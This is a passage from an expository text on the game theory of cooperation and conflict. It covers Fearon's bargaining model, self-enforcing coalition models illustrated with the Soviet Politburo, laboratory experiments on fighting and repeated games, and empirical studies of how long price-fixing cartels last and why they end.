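Patience can also make cooperation harder, because it gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states choose between two deals that both prefer to no deal. Each favours a different one and waits for the other to give way. Once they agree, they enforce the deal by threatening to end cooperation forever.

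A longer future makes more deals enforceable, including unequal ones. The arrangement in which A cheats every third year fails when δ is 0.6 and works when it is 0.9, so only a patient A has a reason to demand it. A patient state also loses less by holding out, because it gains little by giving way today rather than tomorrow.

Suppose each state gets 1 a year from the deal it prefers, gets 0 from the other deal, and loses 5 for every year without a deal. If they discount the future by 10% a year and neither gives way at once, the average wait in Fearon's model is one year. If they discount it by 1% a year, the average wait is ten years.

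The result depends on there being only two possible deals. If the states could offer compromises and knew everything about each other, in most models they would agree immediately. If each state has private information, the theory gives no clear answer. A long wait may still be the only way for a state to show that it can manage without a deal, and when waiting does it little harm, it has to wait longer to show this.

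Fearon offers suggestive evidence. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Border disputes, where a settlement should last for generations, often drag on for decades, while governments quickly agree on brief joint efforts such as steadying a currency. He admits the comparison is rough, since such cases differ in many other ways.

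John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, also accepted the cost of the early Cold War arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give way first. In 1955 he wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output forever, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished".

Studies of international negotiations often find that governments worry more about terms than about cheating. But Fearon warns that governments may never seriously discuss deals they couldn't enforce. Such studies therefore cannot show whether disagreement over terms or difficulty with enforcement prevents more agreements.

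### What patience does for very long-lived agents

Very patient agents could keep agreements that less patient agents could not. At a δ of 0.99, the two generals could tolerate a detection lag of 68 rounds. Very patient agents could also sustain very unequal arrangements, and even agreements that harm everyone outside the group, because the folk theorem holds whether or not outsiders benefit.

They might still take a very long time to agree. In the example with the two deals, the expected loss from delay is about one eleventh of what the two states would have gained together by agreeing at once, at either discount rate. By their own reckoning, then, the patient pair loses no more from ten years of stalemate than the impatient pair loses from one. The longer delay makes a large difference to outsiders, who get ten years to prepare or have to live through ten years of an arms race.

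Patience can also make war more likely when power is shifting. In the earlier example of a declining side facing a rising one, both sides valued the two days equally. If the declining side instead values tomorrow at δ times today, war is worth 0.7 × (1 + δ) − 0.1 to it, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2δ. War is better only if δ is above 0.8. A less patient side would take today's prize and accept the bad terms tomorrow.

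Long-lived agents can still be impatient. States can last for centuries, but their leaders may discount the future heavily because they expect to lose an election or their hold on power.

In a group of three or more, a member who holds out also risks the others making a deal without it. During the talks that led to the Single European Act of 1986, France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. Fearon argues that this risk works much like impatience and should shorten such standoffs, except where the group cannot do without the member who is holding out.

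## Coalitions whose members can turn on each other

In a group of three or more, some members can join forces against the rest. For example, two of three allied generals can kill the third and divide his provinces, but each then has to share power with a partner who has shown he is willing to kill an ally.

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled which coalitions can last when members cannot commit to sparing their partners in the future. They published a later version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

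### The model

Each agent has a fixed amount of power, which might come from soldiers, money or political influence, and a group's power is the sum of its members' powers. A subgroup can remove the other members of its coalition if it holds more than a fraction α of the coalition's total power. When α is 1/2 (majority rule), the subgroup only needs more power than the members it removes. The survivors may then remove more members in the same way. Once the removals stop, the remaining members divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Agents look ahead and care only about this final share.

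A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no subgroup that could remove the rest and would itself last. The definition refers to itself, but it can be applied from the smallest coalitions upward:

1. A single agent is always self-enforcing.
2. A pair fails the test if either agent has enough power to remove the other.
3. A group of three fails if it contains a single agent or a pair that could remove the rest and has already passed the test. Otherwise it passes.
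4. Larger groups follow in order of size, each using the results for the smaller ones.

If the whole group is self-enforcing, it keeps all its members. Otherwise, the new rulers are the self-enforcing subgroup with the least total power among those strong enough to win. Any two subgroups strong enough to win have at least one member in common, because each holds more than half the power. That member prefers the subgroup with less total power because it offers them a larger share.

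Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this procedure picks out exactly one ruling coalition unless two groups are equally strong. They also describe a game in which agents propose coalitions and vote on them, and its equilibria lead to the same result.

### Examples under majority rule

In these examples each agent goes by its power, so "5" is the agent with power 5.

A coalition of two agents with unequal power never lasts, because the stronger agent removes the weaker one and takes everything. This happens whether their powers are 4 and 5 or 4.9 and 5.

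A coalition of three agents, A, B and C, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, lasts. A and B could together remove C, which would raise A's share of the spoils from 3/12 to 3/7. But B would then remove A, so A refuses to join B against C. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason. If C had a power of 8 instead of 5, it would be stronger than A and B combined and would remove them both.

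Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect juntas, small groups of strongmen who rule jointly, to have three members more often than two. Rome fits this only loosely, because Antony and Octavian shared the empire for several years after Lepidus fell. Octavian also pushed Lepidus out without Antony's help, which in the model he could do only if he was stronger than Antony and Lepidus combined.

*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a case in which four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and the strongest loses. The strongest agent cannot win alone, because the others have a combined power of 12. It also outweighs any two of them together, so it would then remove anyone who joined it against the rest. The three weaker agents can safely unite, since none of them outweighs the other two, and they remove the strongest. In an example from *Power,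 Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016), five agents have powers of 16, 17, 18, 20 and 29, and the three weakest, who hold 51 of the 100 units, remove the two strongest.

With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest agent loses instead. The agents with 2, 4 and 7 could remove the agent with 10, but the agent with 7 would then outweigh the other two combined and remove them too. The agents with 4, 7 and 10 can form a lasting coalition, because 4 and 7 together outweigh 10, and they remove the agent with 2.

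The model's result in this example differs from that of an older theory. In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that a coalition should be only just large enough to win, because every extra member takes a share of the prize. The smallest winning coalition here would be agents 2 and 10, with 12 of the 23 units of power. But agent 2 would refuse to join, since agent 10 would remove it next. In the model, agents 4, 7 and 10 rule together, with 21 units. Agents 7 and 10 could win without agent 4, but agent 7 needs agent 4 as protection against agent 10.

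### Why distrust can hold a coalition together

A coalition in this model lasts because any subgroup that could take it over would itself break up. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, for example, member 5 is safe because 3 cannot trust 4. The members do not need to trust one another, and no leader or court has to keep them together.

If 3 and 4 could make binding promises to each other, they would remove 5. Binding promises can therefore break up a large coalition if only some of its members can make them.

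The 2008 article also shows that under majority rule, merging two separate self-enforcing coalitions never produces another self-enforcing coalition. The stronger of the two could remove the other and remain stable on its own. A single agent is always self-enforcing, so adding even one newcomer to a stable coalition of two or more makes it unstable. Losing a member also makes it unstable, because if the remaining members were self-enforcing, the original coalition would have been a merger of that group with a single agent, and so could not have been stable. For example, members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 would remove a newcomer with a power of 0.5, and if the member with a power of 3 died, the strongest member would remove the other.

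This would make it hard for powerful agents to build a dominant coalition by adding allies. But the model does not include an outside enemy like Caesar's assassins, who gave each Roman commander a separate reason to keep his partners alive.

When all the agents are nearly equal in power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. A pair is unstable. A group of three is stable because only a pair could take it over, and that pair would itself be unstable. In a group of four, five or six, some three members can outweigh the rest and form a stable group, so the larger group is unstable. Taking over a group of seven requires at least four members, and groups of four, five and six are unstable, so seven is stable. Each stable size is one more than twice the last. A group of 14 would shrink to seven.

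The agents don't have to be very close in power for this to work. In one of Jandoc's examples, seven agents have powers ranging from 11.5 to 18, and all of them stay in the coalition.

### Why a stricter majority may not help

The table shows whether the group of 3, 4 and 5 becomes safer as the requirement for removing someone rises above a bare majority.

| Share of power needed to remove the rest | Who rules |
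|---|---|
| More than 50% | 3, 4 and 5 |
| More than 58% | 3 and 4 |
| More than 60% | 4 and 5 |
| More than 75% | 3, 4 and 5 |

Suppose three agents have power 3, 4 and 5, and removing one takes more than a threshold share of the current group's power. Raising the threshold to 58% makes it safe for 3 to join 4, who holds only 57% of the pair's power and so can't remove 3 afterwards. Together they hold 58.3% of the whole group's power, which is enough to remove 5. At a threshold of 60%, 3 and 4 can't remove 5, but 4 and 5 can remove 3 because they hold 75% of the group's power. Agent 5 can't then remove 4, because it holds only 56% of the pair's power. At a threshold of 75%, no pair can remove anyone.

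A stricter voting rule (a higher α) makes it harder to remove a member, but it also protects the members plotting the removal from each other. Where nobody enforces voting rules, a higher α could represent a military advantage for defenders, since attackers would need to be much stronger than their target. Better defences could therefore make some alliances less stable, because they would also protect the attackers from each other.

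### The Soviet Politburo

The 2008 article illustrates the model with the Politburo, the highest ruling body of the Soviet Communist Party. By the article's count, the party appointed 40 people to the Politburo between 1919 and 1952, and only 12 were still alive in 1952. The Politburo itself decided to execute 17 of the others. Only one member left the Politburo and was still alive in 1952.

In one hypothetical Politburo, four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and Stalin has 20. This group is stable, although the other four together outweigh Stalin by 22 to 20. If they removed him, the three weakest members would turn on the fourth, whom they outweigh by 12 to 10, so he refuses to take part. Nobody can safely join Stalin in a smaller group either, because he outweighs any three of the others.

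If one of the four weaker members dies, the others have a combined power of at most 19, so Stalin can remove them all. The paper connects this with the purges that followed the suicides of two senior figures in the 1930s and the death of Andrei Zhdanov in 1948. If Stalin dies first, the members with power 3, 4 and 5 remove the member with power 10. The paper compares that member to Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the security police when Stalin died in March 1953. Beria's colleagues had him arrested that June and executed in December.

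The example shows that the model can produce a story like the Soviet one, but it is weak evidence that the model explains what happened. Nobody measured these men's power beforehand, so the numbers could have been chosen to give the right result. If Beria's power had been set at 13 instead of 10, the model would predict that he ruled alone. The fit is also loose. In the model, the member with power 20 removes all the others after a death, but Stalin never did this to the Politburo. Beria's colleagues may simply have feared a man with his own police force, whatever they expected to happen afterwards. A real test would need estimates of each member's power made before the outcome was known, and would have to include ruling groups that stayed together.

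### Whether juntas end in one-man rule

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that juntas tend to turn into dictatorships because they lack strong institutions for sharing power and choosing successors. The stable group of 3, 4 and 5 is a counterexample, but its members care only about where they end up. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that whether a junta turns into a dictatorship depends on how patient its members are.

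Suppose the three divide new spoils every year, and a second removal can come only a year after the first. While the junta lasts, 3 gets 0.25 of the spoils each year. If it helps 4 remove 5, it gets 3/7, or about 0.43, for one year and then nothing, because 4 removes it. Staying loyal is worth 0.25/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. If δ is below about 0.42, this is less than 0.43, so 3 is impatient enough to join the plot, and 4 ends up ruling alone.

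Rumours of a plot can give members a reason to start one, because doubt about the junta's survival lowers δ. In the model, those members would correctly foresee what happens next. Others may join a plot because, like some participants in laboratory versions of the game, they fail to foresee that they will be its next victims.

### If members misjudge each other's power

The model assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. If they don't, one mistaken estimate can decide whether the strongest agent is removed or stays in the ruling group. In the group of 3, 4, 5 and 10, suppose 5 secretly has a power of 7.5. If 3 and 4 help it remove 10, it will outweigh them combined and remove them as well. Had they known its true strength, 3 would have sided with it and 10 to remove 4.

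Agents may also hide their attempts to become stronger. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Svolik in which a dictator's supporters cannot fully observe what he does, so he can take power at their expense and may end up ruling alone. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, the others would see the danger and act while they still could.

Adding up members' powers is another simplification. If members with powers of 3 and 4 fight badly together and lose 30% of their combined strength, it falls from 7 to 4.9, and they cannot stop a member with a power of 5 from removing them both.

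In the model, the winner also loses nothing by removing a rival, unlike in the wars Fearon describes. In a pair with powers of 4 and 5, the stronger member would gain 4/9 of the spoils by removing the weaker one. If it would lose more than that in the fight, it would leave its partner alone and the pair could last. The fear of further removals matters most where members can remove each other quickly and with little loss, as when the victims are a few people in one building.

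### If the losers survive

People who lose a power struggle sometimes survive to take part in the next one. Jandoc studied what happens when they do, in a model where the prize also adds to the winners' power. In his main example, four agents have powers of 1, 1.5, 8 and 10, and the winners divide a prize of 3 every round. Which coalition lasts depends on what happens to the losers and how the winners share the prize.

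| | Shares in proportion to power | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Losers are gone for good** | All four | 1.5, 8 and 10 |
| **Losers survive** | Only all four together; smaller coalitions keep changing | 8 and 10 |

In the lower right case, a pair can last. After one round, the partners' power has grown from 8 and 10 to 9.5 and 11.5. If the stronger partner tried to rule alone, the two outsiders would side with the weaker one, and the three would have 12 against 11.5. The partners gain the same amount each round, so the gap between them stays at 2. The outsiders' combined power stays at 2.5, which is more than the gap, so neither partner can ever drop the other.

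A coalition is more stable when the outsiders it excludes survive. Each partner would need the outsiders if the other attacked, and because everyone knows this, neither partner attacks. The outsiders are therefore never needed, and they get no share of the prize.

In the lower left case, the two weak agents, with strengths 1 and 1.5, keep changing sides. Suppose they start by joining the agent with strength 8 against the agent with strength 10. Their partner takes most of the prize and grows to about 10.3. The weak agents would now get a larger share by joining the other strong agent, so they switch. That agent then grows, and they switch back. Weak agents can do quite well out of a rivalry like this, as long as neither strong agent can win without them.

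When losers survive and winners share equally, the stable coalition sizes also change, from 1, 3, 7 and 15 members to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. We therefore can't infer much from these numbers about how large a real ruling group will be. Under both changes, though, a coalition can still last because the coalitions that would replace it are unstable.

Jandoc's agents also look very far ahead. In another example, five agents have powers of 23, 21, 20, 19 and 17, and the winners share a prize of 1 equally each round. The three weakest agents cannot form a stable coalition, because after 67 rounds the two stronger members would have grown powerful enough to drop the weakest. A real agent in the weakest member's position might be willing to join anyway and collect its share for those 67 rounds.

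Egorov and Sonin, who helped develop the model, now put more weight on struggles that nobody wins. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), they write that the usual state of affairs in many regimes is a balance between factions that cannot defeat each other. They show that such a balance can include many warring factions.

### If the spoils are open to bargaining

A fixed rule for dividing the spoils keeps the model simple, because members who belong to two possible coalitions always agree on which one is better. If shares are proportional to power, they all prefer the coalition with less total power. If shares are equal, they all prefer the one with fewer members. Jandoc shows that members can disagree under a mixture of the two rules, because some then care more about how many partners they have and others about how powerful those partners are.

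A fixed rule does not guarantee a stable coalition either. If losers can never return and equal shares add to the winners' power, Jandoc finds a group of eight in which no coalition is stable. Equal shares gradually even out the members' strength, so a coalition that is safe today may later contain a subgroup able to take over.

If agents could bargain over shares, agent 10 might try to save itself by offering agents 3 and 4 most of the spoils to abandon agent 5. But once agent 5 was gone, agent 10 could remove agents 3 and 4 and keep everything, so the offer is worth little to them unless they receive enough beforehand to protect themselves.

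A ruler who controls the payments may do better by dividing the groups that could oppose him. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model of divide and rule in which the ruler threatens to take tax revenue from any group that opposes him and give it to those who support him. Every group finds the threat credible, so none moves against him and he keeps the revenue for himself. In this model, the groups' failure to unite leaves them all worse off and protects only the ruler.

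## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory, researchers can directly vary one supposed cause of conflict, whereas historical cases rarely show what would have happened without it. Nobody can rerun July 1914 with leaders who cared less about the future, or even measure how much the real leaders cared. In the experiments, people play different versions of a simple game for money, usually with anonymous partners. If behaviour changes when one rule changes, the rule change is probably the cause.

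### Fighting to escape the cost of arms

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, had 72 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a game about armed peace. In each match, two players competed for a prize of 100 points a round, and each paid 30 points for arms. They chose once, at the start of the match, between peace (labelled "split") and fighting (labelled "flip"). If both chose peace, they split the prize and kept 20 points each per round. If either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at even odds. The fight destroyed 30 points of the prize, so in the first round the winner gained 40 points and the loser lost 30. In any later round, the winner had no rival to arm against and took all 100 points, while the loser got nothing.

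After each round, the match continued with a known probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which serves as the discount factor δ. A fight destroys 30 points once but saves the two players a combined 60 points that they would otherwise spend on arms in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is one when the probability is 0.5 and three when it is 0.75. Fighting therefore gives both players a higher average payoff when the probability is above one third.

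| Chance of another round | Average payoff from peace | Average payoff from a fight | Choices to fight | Pairs that stayed at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Players chose to fight more than twice as often when the match could continue. The small difference in how often they fought at continuation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 could be due to chance, although fighting paid far better at 0.75.

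In the first row, about half the pairs fought even though the usual theoretical causes of conflict were absent. Both players knew all the numbers, so neither could bluff, and the match ended after one round, so neither could break a promise later. Peace was also better for both. Players chose to fight only 27% of the time, but one such choice was enough to start a fight. If three players had faced the same decision and chosen to fight at the same rate, with any one of them able to start a fight, only about 39% of groups would have stayed at peace.

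Some of these players may have enjoyed the gamble, and others may not have understood the game. Afterwards, 52 of the 72 players said they had been more likely to fight in longer matches and gave a reason. About two thirds of those 52 had fought more often in both kinds of longer match than in one-round matches, compared with a fifth of the other players. Practice does not seem to have removed the unnecessary fights. In the one session that ran twice as long as the others, players chose to fight in 22% of one-round matches in the first half and 29% in the second.

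Fighting was better than armed peace in the longer matches, but disarming together would have been better still. Two players who split the prize and paid nothing for arms would have averaged 200 points each when the probability was 0.75, compared with 155 from fighting. The rules did not allow this, because McBride and Skaperdas wanted to study rivals who cannot make enforceable agreements about arms. Their results therefore show that people will fight to escape a peace that requires heavy spending on arms, but not whether they could have found a way to keep the peace with less spending. *The Costs of Conflict*, a follow-up experiment, questions the assumption that a fight destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides are armed. It argues that cooperation is more likely if destruction grows with the size of the arsenals.

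### Striking before the balance shifts

The players in McBride and Skaperdas's game are equally strong. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested what happens when one side is declining, using a game much like the earlier two-day example. The 72 subjects were students, and each round had a $1 prize. The rising player offered a share of the prize, and the declining player either accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and the winner took the whole prize in every remaining round. The declining player had a 0.7 probability of winning a fight in the first round but only 0.3 in any later round. Everyone knew these numbers, so private information could not explain any effect of a longer future.

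Half the students played with a 0.3 chance of another round and half with a 0.7 chance. With a 0.7 chance, a match lasts 3.33 rounds on average, so fighting at once is worth about 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = $2.13 to the declining player. The rising player needs to offer only 24 cents in later rounds, so peace would be worth only about $1.56 to the declining player even if they received the entire first-round prize. No offer can therefore match the value of fighting. With a 0.3 chance, fighting is worth 80 cents and the later rounds add about 7 cents to the value of peace, so a first-round offer of 73 cents should prevent a fight.

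In theory, then, declining players should always fight in the longer version and never in the shorter one, but the actual difference was much smaller. Each student played every other student in the session once, then again in a second set of matches. In the first set, declining players rejected first offers about equally often in both versions. In the second, they rejected 63% in the longer version and 51% in the shorter one. A gap that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

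The evidence is stronger for generous offers. When the rising player offered at least 70 cents in the second set, declining players rejected 61% of offers in the longer version and 35% in the shorter one. Comparing only these offers tests the theory better, because many offers in the shorter version were too low to accept. Offers in that version averaged 56 cents in the first set and 63 cents in the second, below the 73 cents the declining player needed. Much of the fighting that the theory did not predict therefore seems to have started because rising players offered too little. They may have thought an offer slightly above half was generous, even though the declining player was more likely to win a fight.

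Tingley also ran the longer version with students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on how repeated play can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Students who had heard the lecture were about 9% more likely to reject a first offer, so they had not simply become more cooperative, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

### When a longer future helps

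Most experiments on repeated play use the prisoner's dilemma, where people generally cooperate more when the game is likely to last longer. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. In the repeated games, players faced the same partner until a random draw ended the match, and then started again with someone else.

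The chance of another round has a small effect on cooperation at first and a larger one as people gain practice. For one typical set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that in the opening round of their first match, people cooperate 49% of the time when the chance of another round is about 0.1 and 62% of the time when it is about 0.9. By the fifteenth match, these figures are 20% and 81%.

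Subjects also cooperated more often when cooperation could be an equilibrium, as the folk theorem would suggest, but far from all of them did. The table shows the share who cooperated in the first round.

| | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Cooperation can be an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Cooperation is worthwhile even if the partner is as likely to defect as to cooperate** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

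The bottom row covers games in which people needed less confidence in their partner. Suppose a general expects the other either to cooperate until somebody cheats or to keep troops every year. With the payoffs in the disarmament example, cooperation is an equilibrium at a δ of 1/2, but only a general who is certain of the other's cooperation should try it. At a δ of 2/3, a 50% chance that the other will cooperate is enough, and at 0.9, about 11% is enough.

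The loss from trusting the wrong partner also matters. In one experiment the temptation to cheat was the same as in the generals' game and the chance of another round was 0.75, but a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times as much as in that game. Players then needed to be 80% confident in their partner for cooperation to be worthwhile, compared with about 33% in the generals' game. Much as in the stag hunt, cooperation was an equilibrium but a risky one, and very few players cooperated.

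Several experiments also compare random endings with known ones. Once people have some practice, they usually cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when they do not know which round will be last. A public goods experiment found no such difference in average contributions, although contributions fell more sharply by the final round when everyone knew it was coming. People therefore respond to a known ending, but they do not generally give up on cooperation from the first round as the strict argument implies they should.

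These results are compatible with the two experiments on fighting. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, by Dal Bó, used continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and McBride and Skaperdas deliberately chose the same values. In Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was about four times as common at 0.75 as in a single round. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, peace fell from 51% of pairs to 8% as the probability rose from 0 to 0.75.

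The difference lies in what a player gains or loses in the later rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, more rounds mean a larger penalty for cheating, because the partner can still retaliate. In the other two games, more rounds make winning a fight more rewarding, because the winner keeps the whole prize for the rest of the match and the loser can do nothing about it. Keeping rivals dealing with each other for longer is therefore sound advice when the victim of a betrayal can retaliate, but it may make things worse when one side can win permanently.

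Laboratory experiments can only imitate permanent victory. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, losers sat out the rest of the match and then began another with a new partner. The 30 points a loser gave up in a fight were worth at most 75 cents, and everyone started with enough points to avoid going bankrupt. People who could lose their lives or their country might be more reluctant to gamble, or more afraid of being attacked first. The comparison between short and long matches is still informative because the same players faced both with the same small stakes. But the percentages are a poor guide to how often real rivals would fight. These games also include only the two players, so they can measure what the players lose through conflict but not whether it protects anyone else.

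### Whether weak members see the danger

Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, tested the theory that members of a coalition stay together because each fears what would happen after the first betrayal. Undergraduates at the University of Hawaii played in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. No member could win alone, as in the group of 3, 4 and 5. Jandoc first described the experiment in the 2016 dissertation.

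In each round, the computer chose one player to propose a coalition, and the proposed members voted on it. If members with more than half the power agreed, anyone left out was eliminated and the survivors played on. The game ended when one player remained, or when a coalition was still intact after each member had a chance to propose another. The remaining players shared a prize, often $5, in proportion to their power.

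The theory predicts that all three players will stay together and receive $1, $1.75 and $2.25. Player 20, the weakest, should refuse to pair with player 35, who could then remove player 20 and take all $5. The pair is tempting because player 20 would get about $1.82 if it lasted.

The three-member coalition almost never made up more than half of the coalitions that formed. Most of the weakest players proposed it, and almost all of them accepted it when someone else proposed it. The two stronger players tended to propose a pair instead, especially one with the weakest player, and about half of the weakest players accepted. Nearly everyone with a power of 45 also accepted a pair, but this agrees with the theory, since a player with 45 is the stronger member of any pair they join.

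The stronger players' proposals seem more reasonable given how their partners behaved. Suppose 45 proposes a pair to 20, who has a 50% chance of accepting. If 45 then removes 20 and takes the $5, the proposal is worth at least $2.50 on average, even if a refusal leaves 45 with nothing. That is more than the $2.25 that 45 would get from the coalition of three. The advantage is larger for 35, whose share of the three-member coalition is only $1.75. The theory assumes that everyone looks ahead and knows that everyone else does too. If enough weak members do not look ahead, a strong member can gain by trying to split the group, even when the coalition would have been stable among more careful players.

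The three-member coalition became more common as the subjects gained experience. Subjects could learn from their own elimination because they returned for the next game, whereas members of a real junta may have to learn from the elimination of others.

Jandoc also raised the prize to $20 in some games and $50 in others, which made the predicted coalition only slightly more common. Carelessness over a small prize is therefore probably not the main reason people failed to form it, although even $50 is worth far less than control of a state.

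Being strong can also deter potential partners. *Too Big to Prevail* reports an experiment in which coalition members could renegotiate how to divide the prize after the coalition had formed. A player could then do worse by being too strong, much as the agent with a power of 10 lost to the group of 3, 4 and 5. At least some people seem to consider what a powerful partner might demand later.

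## How long agreements between rival firms last

A cartel is a group of rival firms that collude to limit competition, usually by fixing prices or dividing up customers. Cartels harm customers when they succeed. They are a useful test of the theories above because real money is at stake. The members are often few and capable, and they can earn much more by cooperating than by competing. But each could gain by secretly undercutting the agreed price, and courts will not normally enforce the agreement.

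In the theory of repeated games, the temptation to cheat grows with the number of firms in the agreement. If *n* identical firms share a profit of 100 a year, a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of the 100 for one year, and then competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Keeping to the agreement is worth (100/*n*)/(1 − δ), so a firm gains nothing by cheating if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. Two firms need a δ of at least 1/2, as the two generals did, while ten firms need at least 0.9.

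In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that secret price cuts make cartels unstable. Later game theorists showed that patient firms could deter such cheating. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, concluded that theory could not settle whether cartels are stable and surveyed the evidence.

### Lifetimes

Cartels last about five years on average, although the average ranges from 3.7 to 10 years across the larger studies surveyed. Lifetimes also vary widely within each study. Many cartels break up in less than a year, many last five to ten years, and some last for decades. In a set of 42 international cartels from the 1990s, a large number lasted only one year, and about twice as many lasted four to six. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

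Some groups of firms apparently never make their agreement work, while others keep theirs for a long time. Five years is not especially short for a business arrangement. Levenstein and Suslow point out that about 62% of the firms that entered American industries between 1963 and 1982 had left within five years.

It can be hard to say when a cartel has ended, because many break down and form again. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel in 1894. In 1906 they formed a stronger one, which lasted fifty years. The historian Torbjörn Lundqvist attributes its longevity to lessons from the earlier failures and to a better industry association. Rivals may therefore learn to cooperate partly through early break-ups.

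Larger cartels do not seem to break up sooner, although in theory they need a higher δ. In Richard Posner's 1970 study of American prosecutions, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. Large cartels usually rely on an industry association to organise them, which may make up for their size. Very small groups may also keep prices high without an explicit agreement, in which case they do not appear in the data.

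### What ends a cartel

Levenstein and Suslow examined case studies of 19 industries, covering 50 periods of cooperation. Competition from firms outside the cartel ended just over a third of these periods, and failure to agree on terms ended about a quarter. War ended about 15%, legal action ended a little over 10%, and cheating ended only three periods.

In other studies, internal conflict accounts for between 24% and 59% of break-ups, but this category includes both cheating and disagreements over market shares. In the case studies, the two together account for about a third, which is within that range. The case studies are probably a better guide to causes because the researchers could often read the cartels' own records. However, they are not a random sample, because researchers tend to pick cartels with long or eventful histories.

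Terms cause so much trouble because a cartel has to keep renegotiating them. When demand changes or one member's costs fall, the old terms no longer suit everyone. In February 2005 members of a European wax cartel met at a hotel in Hamburg and could not agree on prices. The next month one of them, Shell, reported the cartel to the European Commission. Members may therefore have to return to the first of Fearon's two problems, reaching a deal, every time the market changes, even after they have started on the second, enforcing it.

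A cartel can fail even if its members cooperate perfectly, because high prices give other firms a reason to enter the market. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up in 1994. In a case like this, customers benefit mostly from the new competition rather than from distrust among the cartel's members. A junta or a group of leading states may face less of this pressure, because a rival army takes longer to build than a vitamin factory and they can attack it before it is ready.

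Cartels also attack newcomers when they can. Powerpipe, a competitor of a cartel in insulated pipes, complained to the European Commission that the cartel's members had tried to eliminate it by luring away its managers and interfering with its contracts. The complaint helped end the cartel.

### Compensation and punishment

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, looking for features that make a cartel last. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least seven.

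The study used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a cartel still operating at the start of a year will end during it. The model separates prosecution from "natural death", such as collapse through cheating or outside competition. When estimating the risk of one kind of ending, it treats cartels that ended the other way as leaving the sample at that point, so a cartel stopped by prosecutors is not counted as one that fell apart.

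The table shows how several features changed the yearly risk of natural death, with other measured features held constant. A ratio below 1 means a cartel was less likely to collapse.

| Feature of the cartel | Risk compared with cartels without it |
|---|---|
| Scheme for compensating members who sell less than their share | 0.14 |
| Trade association that helps run the cartel | 0.22 |
| A member whose income does not cover its interest payments | 3.4 |
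| Retaliation against a member for cheating | 4.1 |

If an agreement without a compensation scheme had a 10% risk of collapsing each year, a ratio of 0.14 would mean that a scheme reduced the risk to 1.4%. The agreement's chance of lasting ten years, ignoring prosecution, would then rise from 35% to 87%.

The third row fits the theory that cooperation depends on patience. A firm close to bankruptcy has little reason to protect future profits, since it may not survive to earn them. Changes in market interest rates, which affect all firms, had no clear effect.

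A firm that sells more than its quota usually compensates the others by buying from them. Suppose two firms each have a quota of 100 units, the cartel price is 50 and each unit costs 30 to make. One firm sells 110 units and the other sells 90. The first gains 200 from its extra sales, but it must then buy 10 units from the second at the cartel price. It pays 500 for goods it could have made for 300, which cancels its gain and restores the 200 that the second firm lost.

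The payment is the same whether the first firm cheated or was lucky, so the members do not need to know which happened. This avoids the false accusations that can destroy an honest alliance. The scheme also benefits the victim, as does the punishment in which a cheating general disbands alone for a year.

These schemes may not fully explain the longer lifetimes. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that firms need some trust and cohesion to set up such a scheme, and firms like that might have stayed together anyway.

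Retaliation raises a similar problem. A price war might destroy a cartel by wiping out profits and trust, or members might start one because the cartel is already failing. The study cannot show which explanation is right because it records whether a cartel ever retaliated, but not when. The estimate is also uncertain. Among the 57 cartels with data on market concentration, the ratio falls to 2.5, and that result could be due to chance.

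The individual cases suggest that retaliation is often a sign of existing trouble. In the insulated pipe cartel, the producer Løgstør refused the terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader. ABB reacted angrily, and prices in major markets fell by 20%. The firms were fighting over the terms of the deal, and they continued to meet afterwards.

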